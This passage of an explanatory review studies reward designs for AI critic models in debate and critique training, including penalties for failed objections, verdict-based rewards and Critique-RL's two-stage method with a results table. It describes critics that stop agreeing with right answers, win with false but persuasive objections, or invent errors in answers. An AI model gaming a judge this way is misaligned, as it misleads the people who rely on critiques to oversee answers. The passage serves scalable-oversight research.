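The simplest change is to let the critic agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues' critics had this option and seldom objected to right answers, but nobody had trained them to win. The "Honest Broker" critic could also agree, but it stopped doing so during training because agreeing brought almost no reward. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than runs without a critic. Critics probably need to be rewarded for agreeing when they should, as well as being allowed to agree.

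One way to provide this is to penalise failed objections. Suppose a critic gets 1 point for an objection that persuades the judge, loses c points for one that doesn't, and gets 0 for staying silent. It should then object only if its chance of success is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). This threshold is 33% with a penalty of half a point, as in CHAL's scoring, and 75% with a penalty of 3 points.

Rewarding critics for winning favours attacks that the judge can confirm, such as a failing input or a quoted line with an obvious mistake. It discourages quibbles about wording, which rarely won a majority of votes. But it penalises objections for being unpersuasive rather than for being false, so a critic would still benefit from making a sufficiency objection that wins 90% of the time, even if it were false.

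Another version would penalise the critic whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. That should work well against made-up quotations but less well against complaints about rigour, which are hard to disprove. Both versions are still proposals, with no training run to support them.

Another proposal, aimed at attacks saved for the last turn, is for the proposer and the critic to write their closing statements at the same time, so that neither could answer the other's. This would favour objections that the critic makes early and that survive a reply. It would not address a sufficiency objection in the critic's opening, and both sides could still make new, unsupported claims in their closing statements unless the judge ignored them. The closest evidence is that adding a reply turn helped when the judge was weakened, but in that case the proposer had the last word.

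### Rewarding the critic for being right

Developers who know the true answers to some problems can use them to reward the critic. Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, with solutions from a proposer that they didn't train. In the first, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well, which shows that it could often identify wrong answers.

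In the second, the critic earned its reward when the judge reached the true verdict. Its average reward was therefore

p × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − p) × hit rate,

so persuading the judge to reject a right answer now counted against it. The critic did improve, but slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too stubborn to change its mind, but they haven't tested either explanation.

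The first reward doesn't encourage any particular attack, because a bare verdict earns as much as a careful argument. The second favours whatever moves the judge toward the truth, which removes the reason to make sufficiency objections to right answers. But a critic could still earn the second reward by inventing an error in an answer it has recognised as wrong.

### Rewarding the critic for better answers

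Another option is to ask whether the critique helps someone fix the answer. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, trained critics whose comments went to a second model, the actor, which had written the original answer and now revised it. There was no judge to persuade. The researchers first tried three rewards based on the results:

- 1 point if the revised answer is right.
- The change in correctness, which is 1 for fixing a wrong answer, −1 for spoiling a right one and 0 otherwise.
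- 1 point for fixing a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one.

The first two rewards made critics too timid, so they protected right answers but did little to correct wrong ones. Their similar effects aren't surprising, because the two rewards differ only by whether the original answer was right, which the critic can't change. The third reward made critics too aggressive, so they corrected more wrong answers but also spoiled more right ones.

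The third reward encourages aggression because it deducts only 0.2 points when the critic spoils a right answer. Suppose a critic can get the actor to change its answer, and that a change always fixes a wrong answer and always spoils a right one. Under the first reward, the critic should ask for a change only if it estimates that the answer is more likely wrong than right. Under the third, it should ask for one unless it estimates a more than 83% chance that the answer is right.

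Xi and colleagues' solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, it checked each step, judged the final answer, and earned a reward if that verdict was correct. In the second, it earned a reward when the revised answer was right and a smaller one when its verdict was correct. The smaller reward, along with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic, preserved its ability to judge answers.

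The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards critics only for the results of revision.

| Problems | Accuracy without a critic | Accuracy with CTRL | Accuracy with Critique-RL | Correct verdicts, CTRL | Correct verdicts, Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
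| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 78.1% |

The rewards for correct verdicts seem to matter throughout. When the second stage had neither the verdict reward nor the penalty for drifting, a smaller model's correct verdicts fell from 82.8% to 77.7% on MATH and from 69.9% to 61.6% on AQuA.

This design favours attacks that identify a specific false step and explain it clearly enough for the actor to correct it. "Your proof is incomplete" tells the actor little about what to fix, and the critic loses reward for calling a right answer wrong. The design could also favour rebutting attacks, since a critic can make revision easy by simply supplying the correct answer. But the actor tries to use the criticism, whereas a proposer in a debate tries to defeat it, so a critique that helps with revision may not help a weak judge decide who is right.

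The method also requires known correct answers for training, which developers won't have for the tasks where they most need debate. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate can eventually provide accurate training on "fuzzy tasks", which have no answer key. A critic trained on problems with known answers might help on such tasks if its skills carried over. When Xi and colleagues tested the 7B critic on unfamiliar problem sets, it raised accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. On TheoremQA, whose questions require applying theorems, accuracy rose only from 19.4% to 21.4%, barely more than CTRL's 21.1%.
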